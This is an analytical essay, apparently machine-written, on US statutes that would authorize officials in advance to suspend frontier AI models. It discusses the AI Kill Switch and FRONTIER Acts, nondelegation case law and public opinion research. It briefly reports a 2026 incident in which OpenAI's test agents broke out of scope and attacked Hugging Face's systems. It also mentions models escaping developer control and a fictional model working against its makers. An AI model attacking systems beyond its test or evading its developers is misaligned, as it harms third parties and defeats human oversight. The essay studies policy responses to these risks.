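# Laws That Authorize Fast Government Decisions About Frontier AI in Advance

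## Why decisions about frontier AI may have to be fast, and what it means to authorize them in advance

Pre-authorization means that a legislature passes a statute permitting or requiring the executive branch to make a decision later, once the conditions in the statute hold. For example, section 202(c) of the US Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order a power plant to keep running through a shortage without a vote in Congress. Congress wrote that section in 1935 and amended it in 2015, through the *FAST Act*, to deal with emergency orders that force a plant's owner to break an environmental law.

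In 2026 several members of Congress proposed comparable powers over frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. One of their bills, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The sponsors are partly concerned about speed. A model that attacks computer networks or escapes its developer's control could do much of its damage within hours or days, while Congress usually needs months to pass a law. If a statute were already in force, an official could act at once. It is harder to say whether the official's decision would also be democratic, because elected representatives would have voted for the power but not for the particular shutdown.

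### Statutes, agencies and executive orders

In the United States, a statute is normally a bill that both houses of Congress have passed and the president has signed, or that two-thirds of each house have passed again over his veto. An executive branch agency, such as the Department of Commerce, has no general right to give orders to private companies. It needs a grant of power from Congress, called a delegation, which may let it make regulations, which are general rules with the force of law, or issue an order to a single company. The president uses executive orders mostly to instruct agencies. He can direct how they use their existing powers, but he cannot give them a power over companies that neither Congress nor the Constitution provides.

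The FRONTIER Act would include every step in this chain. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, Congress would create a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the Under Secretary would write regulations for AI developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders against a particular model. The regulations and orders would both get their legal authority from the vote in Congress.

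The dispute over state AI laws shows what happens without such a vote. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would displace some of them. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports the argument of Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Butler is a party to the dispute, but the order's design supports him on this point, because the task force has to win in court. Congress could displace the state laws directly, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would displace some.

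### From the attack on Hugging Face to two bills in committee

From 11 to 13 July 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). It told the public the next day, as PYMNTS reported in *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could break into computer systems, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later estimated that about 1,200 agents were in the test and about 700 of them joined the attack, in *Brief independent investigation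 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

On 23 July members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model after a serious incident. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

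The two bills came only twelve days after the first intrusion because their sponsors had done the writing beforehand, so the bills were less of a response to it than the timing suggests. The published file of the AI Kill Switch Act carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that its sponsors had circulated in June.

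After that, Congress moved at its ordinary pace. Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, when the House had one working week left before its election recess, WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* By 19 October the AI Kill Switch Act had twelve cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to the bill tracker PRIA's page *AI Kill Switch Act*. On 26 November, 126 days after its introduction, it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

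Recent changes to the FRONTIER Act have mostly moved it away from its original text. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the original would have blocked new state duties in several areas. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cited a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Their majority is enough to pass a bill through the House, but well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto by President Trump. As of 2 December, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

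The contrast between three days of attack and four months in committee is real, but it makes only a limited case for haste, because a shutdown power would probably not have stopped this attack. The attack had ended before Hugging Face disclosed it, and OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own a week after it ended. During that week, people did not know whose model to shut down. Once OpenAI knew, it moved to contain the agents itself. A legal power to order a halt would have mattered most if OpenAI had been unable or unwilling to act, a situation that did not arise in July 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the incident at all, since its definition leaves out events inside structured testing. Even if it had, the company would have had fifteen days from 20 July, until 4 August, to report.

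The argument for acting fast therefore rests on a worse case than the one that occurred: an attack still under way, with its source known and the developer not stopping it. It seems reasonable to plan for that case. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) quoted one supporter, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who pointed out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models.

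### Four places a fast decision can get its authority

The quickest source of authority is the company's own consent, because the developer controls the machines and needs nobody's permission to stop them. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If a company disagrees, officials can only try to persuade it. The public also has no vote on what the signatories promised or on whether they keep to it.

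An official can also act without clear authority and ask the legislature to approve afterwards. Abraham Lincoln did this in the spring of 1861, when he enlarged the army and navy while Congress was away, and Congress approved those measures that August. This approach keeps the legislature involved and lets its members vote on an actual decision whose facts they know, but only after the official has acted. Until that vote, a company ordered to shut off an AI model could ignore the order or ask a court to block it, because its legality would be doubtful. A cautious official might foresee the lawsuit and never sign the order. If the order did take effect, the model would be off and its customers gone elsewhere by the time legislators voted, so rejecting the order might restore very little.

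Congress might instead pass a special law during the crisis, and it can do so very quickly. Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks on 6 March 1933, and on 9 March Congress took up, passed and sent him the Emergency Banking Act, which also approved what he had done in the days before. Most members of the House voted without a printed copy. But Roosevelt was a new president with a large majority behind him, and everyone could see the banking collapse.

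The permitting bill that Congress finished in December 2026 is a better guide to the present Congress. It ran to nearly 500 pages and was meant to speed up energy and building projects. Senators introduced it in September. The Senate passed it on 19 November by 62 votes to 33, after two senators had held up the schedule over amendments, and the House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). Even with strong backing from party leaders and industry, the bill took more than two months. Opponents still thought this was too fast. Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, complained that the bill had skipped the usual hearings and markups, the sessions in which a committee amends a bill line by line, as Neenan (2026) reported in *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote*.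 A crisis law on AI would probably get even less scrutiny and still might arrive too late.

Congress has shown some interest in speeding up its own response. In November, a bipartisan group of House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues describe as a rapid-response body that will investigate the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's reaction. The caucus can advise but has no power to order anything.

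Under pre-authorization, legislators hold hearings, amend the text and vote before anyone knows which company or model the law will be used on, which removes some of the temptation to favor friends or punish enemies. Officials can then act within hours, and a company that refuses to comply is breaking the law. But members voting in 2026 would have to describe a danger that may appear in 2029, in a model whose abilities they cannot predict, and the vaguer their description, the more they leave officials to decide.

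*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, imagines a very different kind of fast decision. A leading American AI company finds evidence that its newest model is working against its makers, and a whistleblower leaks it. The White House expands its contract with the company and sets up a small Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders. The committee votes on whether to keep using the model or slow down, and the story splits at that vote into two endings, in one of which humanity dies out.

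The committee in the story is fast and reasonably well informed, and some of its members answer to an elected president. But its authority comes from a contract rather than a statute, so the company is both a party to the arrangement and a judge of its own model. Congress has not decided who sits on the committee, what evidence should oblige it to stop, or who can overrule it. A citizen who disliked the outcome would struggle to find the vote that put those people in charge. Passing a statute would require such a vote, but the statute could simply give the same ten or twelve people the same free choice, and it is not obvious that the result would be much more democratic.

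### What happens if officials do nothing

Statutes that authorize a decision in advance can take three forms, which are easiest to tell apart by considering what happens if the responsible officials are slow, undecided or absent.

Under a licensing regime, the activity stays forbidden if the government does not act. In the United States, for example, a company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so the drug stays off the market if the agency never answers. A licence requirement for frontier models would block their release or training in the same way. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has the same default but does not use a licence. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks, as the law firm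 Crowell & Moring (2026) explained in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*. The pause would continue if the government never set up the agency.

A mandated halt also ends in a stop, but only after a specified event. Suppose Congress required a company to take a model offline whenever the model copied itself to computers outside the company's control. The company could run the model freely until that happened, and would then have to stop even if no official had reviewed the case. The weakness is that someone still has to establish that the copying took place, and the first to know will often be the company, which has the most to lose from reporting it. One provision of the FRONTIER Act comes close to a mandated halt. An independent assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but the Secretary need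 only consider an order.

With an emergency-order power, the model keeps running until an official signs an order. Both of the July bills rely on this kind of power. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary "may" order a company to act, so a Secretary who doubts the evidence or fears the cost to the economy can decline to do so. Once the Secretary has issued an order, the company can ask for reconsideration, but if it gets no answer within five days, the request counts as refused and the order stands. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order lapses after a fixed period unless the Secretary acts again.

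The form of the law therefore determines which mistake a government is more likely to make. Licences and mandated halts will sometimes stop a harmless model, while an emergency-order power will sometimes leave a dangerous one running. The likelihood of the second mistake depends heavily on who holds office. On 14 September President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and a Secretary whom he can fire might be slow to sign an order based on that fear. Yet in June his administration had already restricted two of Anthropic's models over a reported way around the safeguards on one of them, using a law that Congress had written for exports.

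## How a statute could make a later decision democratic

If the Secretary of Commerce suspended a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act, the only vote in Congress behind the order would be the one on the Act itself, perhaps years earlier. Anyone who calls the suspension democratic has to derive its authority from that earlier vote. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The legislature made a real choice about when and how officials may use the power.
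2. The later decision is one that the law contemplated.
3. The law's conditions constrain the official who decides.
4. The public and its representatives can still contest, revise or end what the official does.

If all four conditions hold, the decision has the statute's democratic authority, and people who dislike it owe it the same respect they owe any other law that passed against their wishes.

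A power of attorney works similarly. Suppose a woman going abroad signs a paper that lets her brother sell her house for at least $300,000. If he sells it for $320,000, the sale is in a sense her own act, even though she never met the buyer. It would be much less so if the paper had let him do anything he liked with her property, if he had sold her car instead, if nobody could check the price, or if she had no way to cancel the arrangement. Each of these corresponds to the failure of one premise. Unlike the woman, a legislature also binds people who opposed the arrangement, and the conditions may be all those people gained from the vote.

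A parliament's vote for a statute does not by itself make later decisions under it democratic. On 23 March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own, including laws that departed from the constitution. The police had already arrested many Communist deputies, and only the Social Democrats voted against the Act. It was due to expire in 1937, but by then no free parliament remained to let it lapse. The deputies had decided almost nothing about what the cabinet would do and had left nobody able to stop it.

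One test of whether Congress made a real choice is whether an honest official could read the statute and conclude that an order he wants to sign is illegal. Under the FRONTIER Act he sometimes could. A model that leaks customers' addresses does not present an imminent catastrophic risk, so an order against it would be illegal however much he dislikes its maker. But the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" does not by itself settle whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster next month is enough. Congress would have left that judgment to the official, so his order would inherit only part of Congress's authority. A short duration, published reasons and judicial review might make up for some of the vagueness, but the vagueness would matter more if the order lasted years.

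### The official as a transmission belt

The argument is easiest to accept if the official adds nothing of his own. Richard Stewart, a Harvard law professor, called this the traditional model of the field in *The Reformation of American Administrative Law* (1975). In this model, only the legislature may authorize the government to coerce private people. The agency applies that authorization to particular cases, using procedures that help it get the facts right, and a court checks that it has stayed within its instructions. Stewart compared the agency to a transmission belt that carries the legislature's will to the person who must obey.

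He objected that statutes often give agencies little direction. In 1934, for instance, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to license radio stations according to the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", which leaves open nearly every question that matters to an applicant. When a statute does not settle a case, an official whom voters did not choose decides it.

Stewart did not think judges could solve this by demanding precise statutes. Some subjects change too fast, legislators have little time or incentive to be precise, and judges have no neutral measure of how much precision is enough. He also rejected the hope, common in the 1930s, that experts could fill the gap, because choosing between competing interests is not a technical problem. By the time Stewart wrote, American courts were making agencies hear all the affected groups and give adequate weight to their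 views, so that the agency's procedure worked a little like a legislature. Stewart had doubts about this too, since well-organized groups are better at turning up and the hearings slow decisions down.

The transmission belt model fits a mandated halt fairly well, since the official would only have to confirm that the trigger had occurred. It fits an emergency order much less well, because the official has to judge how likely and how bad a future event is. Hearing every affected group first would also defeat the purpose of acting within hours.

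Henry Richardson, a philosopher at Georgetown, argued in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) that officials cannot avoid settling ends as well as finding means, because the goals in statutes are vague and conflict with each other, and people often discover what they want from a goal only when they see what they would have to give up for it. For example, a Secretary deciding whether to switch off a model that hospitals use to schedule operations may know that some operations will be late if she does, and that there is a small chance of something far worse if she does not. Engineers can help her estimate that chance, but she cannot determine by measurement how many late operations are worth accepting to avoid it.

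Richardson feared domination, meaning that officials could impose duties on people who have no fair way to influence them. He wanted the public to take part in reasoning about what an agency's rules should achieve while the agency is still writing them. One way to do this is notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a draft and must respond to significant objections.

There would be no time for public debate during an emergency, but there could be before one. The officials who write regulations under the FRONTIER Act could use notice and comment to produce a public document on emergency orders. It could set out how likely a harm must be to count as imminent and which users should get a warning before a shutdown. Hospitals and developers could argue about the draft. An emergency order would then draw on two democratic steps, the vote in Congress and the public debate over the document.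 This would help only if the Secretary had to follow the document, and a later administration could rewrite it.

### Whether legislators want to make the choice

Stewart's legislators leave gaps partly because precision is hard. Other critics think that legislators like the gaps.

In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), the political scientist Theodore Lowi argued that a statute without standards replaces law with bargaining. In his view, an agency that has only a general goal will negotiate with the best-organized groups, and its policy will reflect their strength. Lowi wanted courts to strike down such statutes, a remedy that concerns the legal test for delegation.

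David Schoenbrod came to a similar view as an environmental lawyer who sued the Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s over lead in gasoline. In *Power Without Responsibility* (1993), he distinguished statutes that set a goal from statutes that set a rule of conduct. Congress adopted the goal of healthy air in the Clean Air Act of 1970 and left the agency to decide who would have to pay for it. Members of Congress could take credit for clean air and then complain to the agency on behalf of the companies it regulated. Schoenbrod thought that Congress would have cut lead sooner if it had been forced to vote on it.

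Schoenbrod (2003), *Politics and the Principle That Elected Legislators Should Make the Laws*, opens with a cab driver who heard that Congress was holding a hearing on whether it delegates too much, and wondered why members wanted to hear about that when they already knew the answer. Testimony from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, drew on Schoenbrod's work and called delegation a "political shell game", in which legislators support the benefits of regulation and oppose its costs.

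This criticism applies directly to the AI Kill Switch Act. A member who votes for it can tell voters that he acted against rogue AI, then blame the Secretary of Homeland Security either for failing to stop a dangerous model or for stopping a harmless one that local businesses rely on. Long hearings would not fix this, because members could debate for months and still avoid deciding who should bear the losses from a mistake. Schoenbrod's distinction suggests looking for provisions in which members have taken a position that could lose them votes. The FRONTIER Act has some, such as the computing threshold and the fixed period after which an order lapses. But the Secretary mostly decides how much danger justifies a shutdown, which is the decision most likely to make enemies.

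In the best-known reply, *Prodelegation*, Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw (1985) doubted that precise statutes would make legislators much more accountable. Voters choose between candidates with rough bundles of positions, and they learn little about a candidate from a vote on a long bill full of compromises. He also pointed out that Congress finds it hard to amend statutes, so they stay in force for years while voters change their minds. A new president can respond to the change only if the statutes leave room. On this view, broad delegation makes government more democratic because it lets presidential elections affect policy.

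Mashaw is right that voters cannot follow every clause, but his argument is weaker for decisions about catastrophic risk. Suppose voters elect a president who thinks the danger is a hoax, and his Secretary never signs an order. Mashaw could call that responsiveness and tell voters who disagree to win the next election. That answer is reasonable when a policy is reversible, but it offers little if permanent harm occurs before the election.

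His argument also assumes that the president has the more relevant mandate. This is doubtful in late 2026, because the most recent national vote in which AI mattered was for Congress. In one exit poll from the November elections, cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Some of these people were probably thinking about electricity bills, so the result is not a mandate for emergency orders.

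In practice, the person voters can hold responsible may not be the person who decides. *Subdelegating Powers* (*Columbia Law Review*, 2017) describes how agency heads delegate much of their power, so that career staff with job protection often make decisions that Congress assigned to their superiors. A statute could forbid the Secretary to delegate the power to sign an emergency order, but career staff would still prepare the evidence, and with a few hours to decide she might have little else to go on. Relying on staff could be an advantage, since people the president cannot easily fire are harder to pressure, but it weakens the link Mashaw draws between the election and the order.

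### If statutes barely bind the executive

In *Interring the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2002), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule claimed that "there just is no constitutional nondelegation rule". They reasoned that when Congress passes a statute empowering an official, it uses its legislative power and gives none of it away. An official who stays within the statute is carrying out the law. If this is correct, a later decision can inherit authority from almost any grant of power.

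Their later book, *The Executive Unbound* (2010), argues that in a crisis the executive has the information and moves first. Legislators mostly approve what it wants, judges hesitate to overrule it, and government lawyers interpret the statute's conditions loosely. Politics restrains presidents, mainly through their need to stay popular and be believed. If so, the conditions in most emergency laws do not constrain the official, and an order gets whatever democratic authority it has from the president's standing with the public rather than from the statute.

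The record of emergency statutes gives them considerable support, but an order to shut down an AI model differs from most of their cases. A president who sends troops abroad commands the people who carry out the decision, whereas a Secretary who orders a model shut down depends on a private company that can afford lawyers to challenge the order in court the same day.

The closest precedent is President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize the mills. The majority noted that in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and rejected it. Truman returned the mills. One case does not refute a general theory, but this one suggests that statutes matter more when the government needs a rich company to obey.

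### A majority that has left office

Legislators who vote for an emergency power in 2026 may be out of office when an official uses it. Thomas Jefferson thought this was a problem for all legislation. He argued in a September 1789 letter to James Madison that no generation has the right to bind the next, and that every law should lapse after nineteen years. He wrote that later voters' power to repeal a law was not enough, because factions and private interests make it hard to get a repeal through the legislature. Madison replied that people who live under a law without repealing it can be taken to accept it.

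So the disagreement depends largely on how easy repeal is. Repealing an American emergency power is very hard, because the president whose officials hold the power can usually veto the repeal. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act in 2026 and had not repealed it by 2029, that would be weak evidence that the Congress of 2029 approved of it. With an expiry date, the power would end unless later members voted to renew it.

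The death of the legislators who passed a law matters more for an emergency power than for a law against theft. The theft law itself specifies what people may not do, but an old emergency law requires them to obey an official those legislators had never heard of. A member of Congress might trust the present Secretary of Homeland Security with a shutdown power and be horrified by a later one. The older the statute, the more its democratic authority depends on conditions that would restrain a Secretary whom the legislators who passed it would not have trusted.

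The lame-duck session that Lieu is counting on would be an extreme case, because voters have already replaced the House that would pass his bill. The objection is mild here, since the bill has sponsors in both parties and Lieu's own party is about to take over. It would be much stronger if a departing majority used its last weeks to create a power that the incoming majority opposed.

### People in other countries

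An American statute gets its authority from American voters, but people everywhere use American models and could be hurt by them. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it, and he accepted that this leads to something close to a worldwide electorate. Others would give a vote only to people whom the decision binds. If the US government ordered a developer to suspend a model, a clinic in Kenya might lose the software it uses to read X-rays, even though the order would not bind the clinic. The clinic would have a democratic complaint on Goodin's view but probably not on the narrower one.

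The argument does not fully succeed on either view. Even if the clinic has no right to vote on the order, its staff cannot contest or revise it as Americans can, so the premise about contesting the decision fails for them. The statute can make the order authoritative for the developer and for people who live under American law. For everyone else, the order needs another justification, such as an agreement with their own government or the harm that the order prevents.

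The harm that an order to shut down a model prevents is often a good justification for its effects on people abroad. A government that stops its own company from endangering them restrains the company without claiming to rule the people it protects. Leaving the model running would also have imposed a risk on them without their vote. An order that cut off foreign users while Americans kept the model would be harder to defend this way, because foreigners would lose access for somebody else's benefit.

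### What the public accepts

Whether an order deserves obedience is a different question from whether people think it does, and the answers often differ. *Executive Power in Crisis* (Lowande and Rogowski, 2021) reports a survey of more than 8,000 American adults about eleven possible emergency measures, conducted on 30 March 2020, early in the pandemic. About 36% supported delaying the November election, and 32% supported dissolving Congress until its members were safe. Both measures would have been undemocratic even with 60% support. Public acceptance still matters in practice, because an order that most people think is illegitimate will be harder to enforce. Posner and Vermeule consider public opinion the main restraint on a president.

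Legal authority seems to affect what people regard as legitimate. Braman (2016), in *Exploring Citizen Assessments of Unilateral Executive Authority*, gave students and paid online participants an invented news article about a proposed presidential action. She varied whether the legal experts in the article thought the president clearly had the authority, clearly lacked it, or might have it. Participants distinguished between whether an action was legitimate and whether it was desirable. Their views of its legitimacy depended mainly on the president's legal authority and on how satisfied they were with President Obama. Feelings about Obama may have mattered most when the experts agreed he lacked authority, which suggests people are readier to excuse a president they like.

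Researchers disagree about whether the public punishes a president for bypassing Congress. Reeves and Rogowski (2018), in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, ran three experiments with about 1,700 adults. Respondents read about an imaginary presidential candidate with a policy. Some read that he would work with Congress to pass a bill, and others that he would act without Congress. Acting alone reduced support for the candidate by 12 percentage points when the policy was medical marijuana, by 9 when it was a corporate tax cut, and by 3 when it was sending troops to Eastern Europe, though the last difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The share who believed that the candidate respected the rule of law fell by at least 19 points on every issue.

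Their candidates had no party, and respondents had no prior opinion of them. When researchers ask about real presidents, the penalty mostly disappears. *Americans' partisan and policy preferences trump constitutional concerns* (Christenson and Kriner 2016) summarizes an experiment in which 73% of respondents backed Obama's plan to cap student loan payments when he pursued it through legislation, and 71% when he acted alone. Republicans liked the plan much less than Democrats did, but neither group cared about the method.

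Goehring and Lowande (2024) ran a larger test, reported in *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking*, with 4,350 respondents in September 2020. It covered fifteen policies and two presidents, Obama and Trump, and also found no penalty for acting alone. Respondents who read about an executive order thought the president had less respect for the rule of law, but this barely affected their approval of him. That makes the studies easier to reconcile. People notice when a president bypasses Congress and think he respects the law less, but they mostly set this aside if they already know his party.

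A crisis does not seem to make people care more about whether a measure comes from Congress or the president. In their pandemic survey, Lowande and Rogowski randomly described each measure either as a law that Trump and Republicans in Congress had passed or as an executive order that Trump had signed. The description made no difference to support, even in counties with many cases. Of these experiments, this one is closest to an AI emergency, and it suggests that a statute may not make a shutdown more acceptable. But the description of the law mentioned only one party, so respondents had no reason to think that the president's opponents had agreed to it. A bill with sponsors from both parties might win more support.

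None of these comparisons between bills and orders tests pre-authorization. The president in them either works with Congress or acts without it, whereas a Secretary using the FRONTIER Act would act without a new vote but with power Congress had already granted. Someone could test this fairly cheaply by adding a group who read that Congress had granted the power two years earlier. The closest evidence so far is Braman's, where clear legal authority helped.

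In five further experiments by Christenson and Kriner, which Boston University described in *Profs Kriner & Christenson on Unilateral Action in AJPS*, objections from Congress reduced public support for unilateral action. A statute passed in advance would take away the objection that the president had ignored Congress. Members could still argue that the danger was not real or that the Secretary had broken the statute's conditions, though clear conditions would make the second claim easier to judge.

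The public does seem to punish failure. When Goehring and Lowande surveyed their respondents again about a week later, those who learned that the policy had not achieved its goal were about 6 points less likely to approve of how the president had handled the issue. This could give officials a poor incentive in AI emergencies. If a Secretary shuts down a model and nothing terrible happens, people will see the interrupted services but not the disaster she may have prevented. An official who expects voters to judge her by visible results has a reason to wait for proof, and fast decisions are supposed to avoid that delay.

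### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported in June 2026 that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. This result is less informative than it looks, because the question named no mechanism and a voter could agree while imagining a switch that only the company controls. Asking people to agree or disagree with a reassuring statement also tends to produce high numbers. The institute's question about government review of the most capable models gave voters a choice between required and voluntary review, and they preferred required review by 65% to 22%. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters and found 68% in favor of pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence and 25%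 against, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

By contrast, only 35% of the 1,976 adults in a February Morning Consult poll supported using emergency laws to force an AI company to comply with the government, and 45% were opposed, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The poll took place during a dispute over whether Anthropic could refuse to let the military use its technology for purposes such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Compliance in that dispute meant removing a company's limits, whereas a shutdown order would impose one. Americans may well support an emergency power to restrain AI but oppose the same power when the government uses it to get more out of AI. If so, the public would be more likely to accept a statute if Congress wrote in conditions that allowed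 only restraints than if it granted a general power over AI companies.

Americans also doubt the people who would hold the power. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% thought that AI was developing too fast, but respondents had little confidence in either party to manage it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In a CBS News poll, two-thirds thought that government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that people use AI appropriately. A Secretary who ordered a popular model offline would be asking Americans to trust the government on AI, which most currently do not.

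## How much choice a legislature may hand over

The argument's first premise is that the legislature made a real choice about when and how officials may use the power. American courts enforce a similar requirement, the nondelegation doctrine. Article I of the Constitution gives "all legislative Powers" to Congress, and the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not pass them on. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model, its developer could argue that Congress had violated the doctrine by leaving the Secretary to make the law as well as apply it.

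The Cato Institute's *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* traces the reasoning to John Locke, who argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that the people lend legislators their power, so legislators have no right to lend it to somebody else. In the earlier example of a power of attorney, the brother could not sign the paper over to a cousin, but he could ask the cousin to put up the "for sale" sign. Most of the case law is about whether a legislature has handed over its power or only asked for help in using it.

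### Laws that wait for a fact

The early cases were fairly easy because Congress had decided almost everything except whether some event had happened. In 1810 Congress wanted Britain and France to stop seizing American ships. It provided that if one stopped and the other did not follow within three months, a lapsed trade ban would revive against the country that had not stopped. The president had to proclaim that the condition had been met. James Madison proclaimed in November that France had revoked its decrees, and the ban on British goods returned in February 1811.

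Officials then seized cargo that the brig *Aurora* had brought from Britain. The cargo's owner argued that Congress had let the president make law by proclamation. In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Supreme Court saw no reason why Congress could revive a law outright but not conditionally.

This is the model for a mandated halt, and it shows that applying a factual trigger can take a lot of judgment. Madison relied on a letter in which the French foreign minister promised to revoke the decrees on certain conditions, but French ships kept seizing American ones. Madison had to decide whether a promise counted as a revocation, and his answer helped bring on a war with Britain.

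Later cases involved findings that depended more on judgment. In 1890 Congress let sugar, coffee, tea and a few other goods into the country free of duty. It directed the president to suspend this exemption for any country whose own duties on American goods he deemed "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", and the statute set the duties that would then apply. In *Field v. Clark* (1892) the Court upheld the law, describing the president as an agent who merely ascertained an event. But whether a foreign tariff is unreasonable is a matter of opinion, and two justices thought this part of the law did delegate legislative power.

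By 1928 the Court had stopped claiming that officials only found facts. A 1922 statute set a duty of four cents a pound on barium dioxide, an industrial chemical, and let the president change the duty by up to half to make up for differences in production costs between countries. President Coolidge raised it to six cents, and an importer sued. In *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States*, Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that Congress may delegate if it lays down "an intelligible principle" that the official must follow, a test judges still use.

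### The two statutes that failed

The Supreme Court has struck down only two federal delegations for handing over too much choice, both in 1935. Both were in the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, Franklin Roosevelt's main program for reviving industry.

One provision let the president ban interstate shipments of oil pumped in excess of state quotas. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court objected that Congress had given him no policy or criterion to follow, so he could impose the ban, lift it or never use it, for any reason.

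The other provision let the president approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, which trade associations usually drafted. The Schechter brothers, who slaughtered chickens in Brooklyn, were convicted under the poultry code of letting customers pick individual birds. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, the Court unanimously overturned their convictions. Even Justice Benjamin Cardozo, who had voted to uphold the oil provision, called the codes "delegation running riot".

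The doctrine has had little effect on federal statutes since. *Clarke on Justice Gorsuch Meeting the Moment* (Clarke, 2026) adapts the law professor Cass Sunstein's joke that nondelegation has had one good year and more than two hundred bad ones. The *Harvard Law Review*'s note on the latest big case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

### What the Supreme Court requires now

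In 2019 the Supreme Court seemed close to reviving the doctrine. A 2006 statute required sex offenders to register and let the attorney general specify how this applied to the roughly half a million people convicted before it passed. In *Gundy v. United States*, Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices, read the statute as requiring the attorney general to register all these people as soon as feasible, which left him little discretion beyond the timing. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote to uphold the statute but said he would be willing to reconsider the test in another case.

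Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, and Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas joined him. He thought Congress must make the policy decisions itself when it regulates private conduct, but may let officials fill in details, make a law's effect depend on a fact that officials find, or give the executive tasks that are not legislative. Justice Brett Kavanaugh had just joined the Court and took no part, so a majority for Gorsuch's approach looked possible.

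In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a non-profit's argument that Congress had given away its power to tax. Phone companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The statute requires whatever sum is "sufficient", and the Federal Communications Commission works out the rate each quarter.

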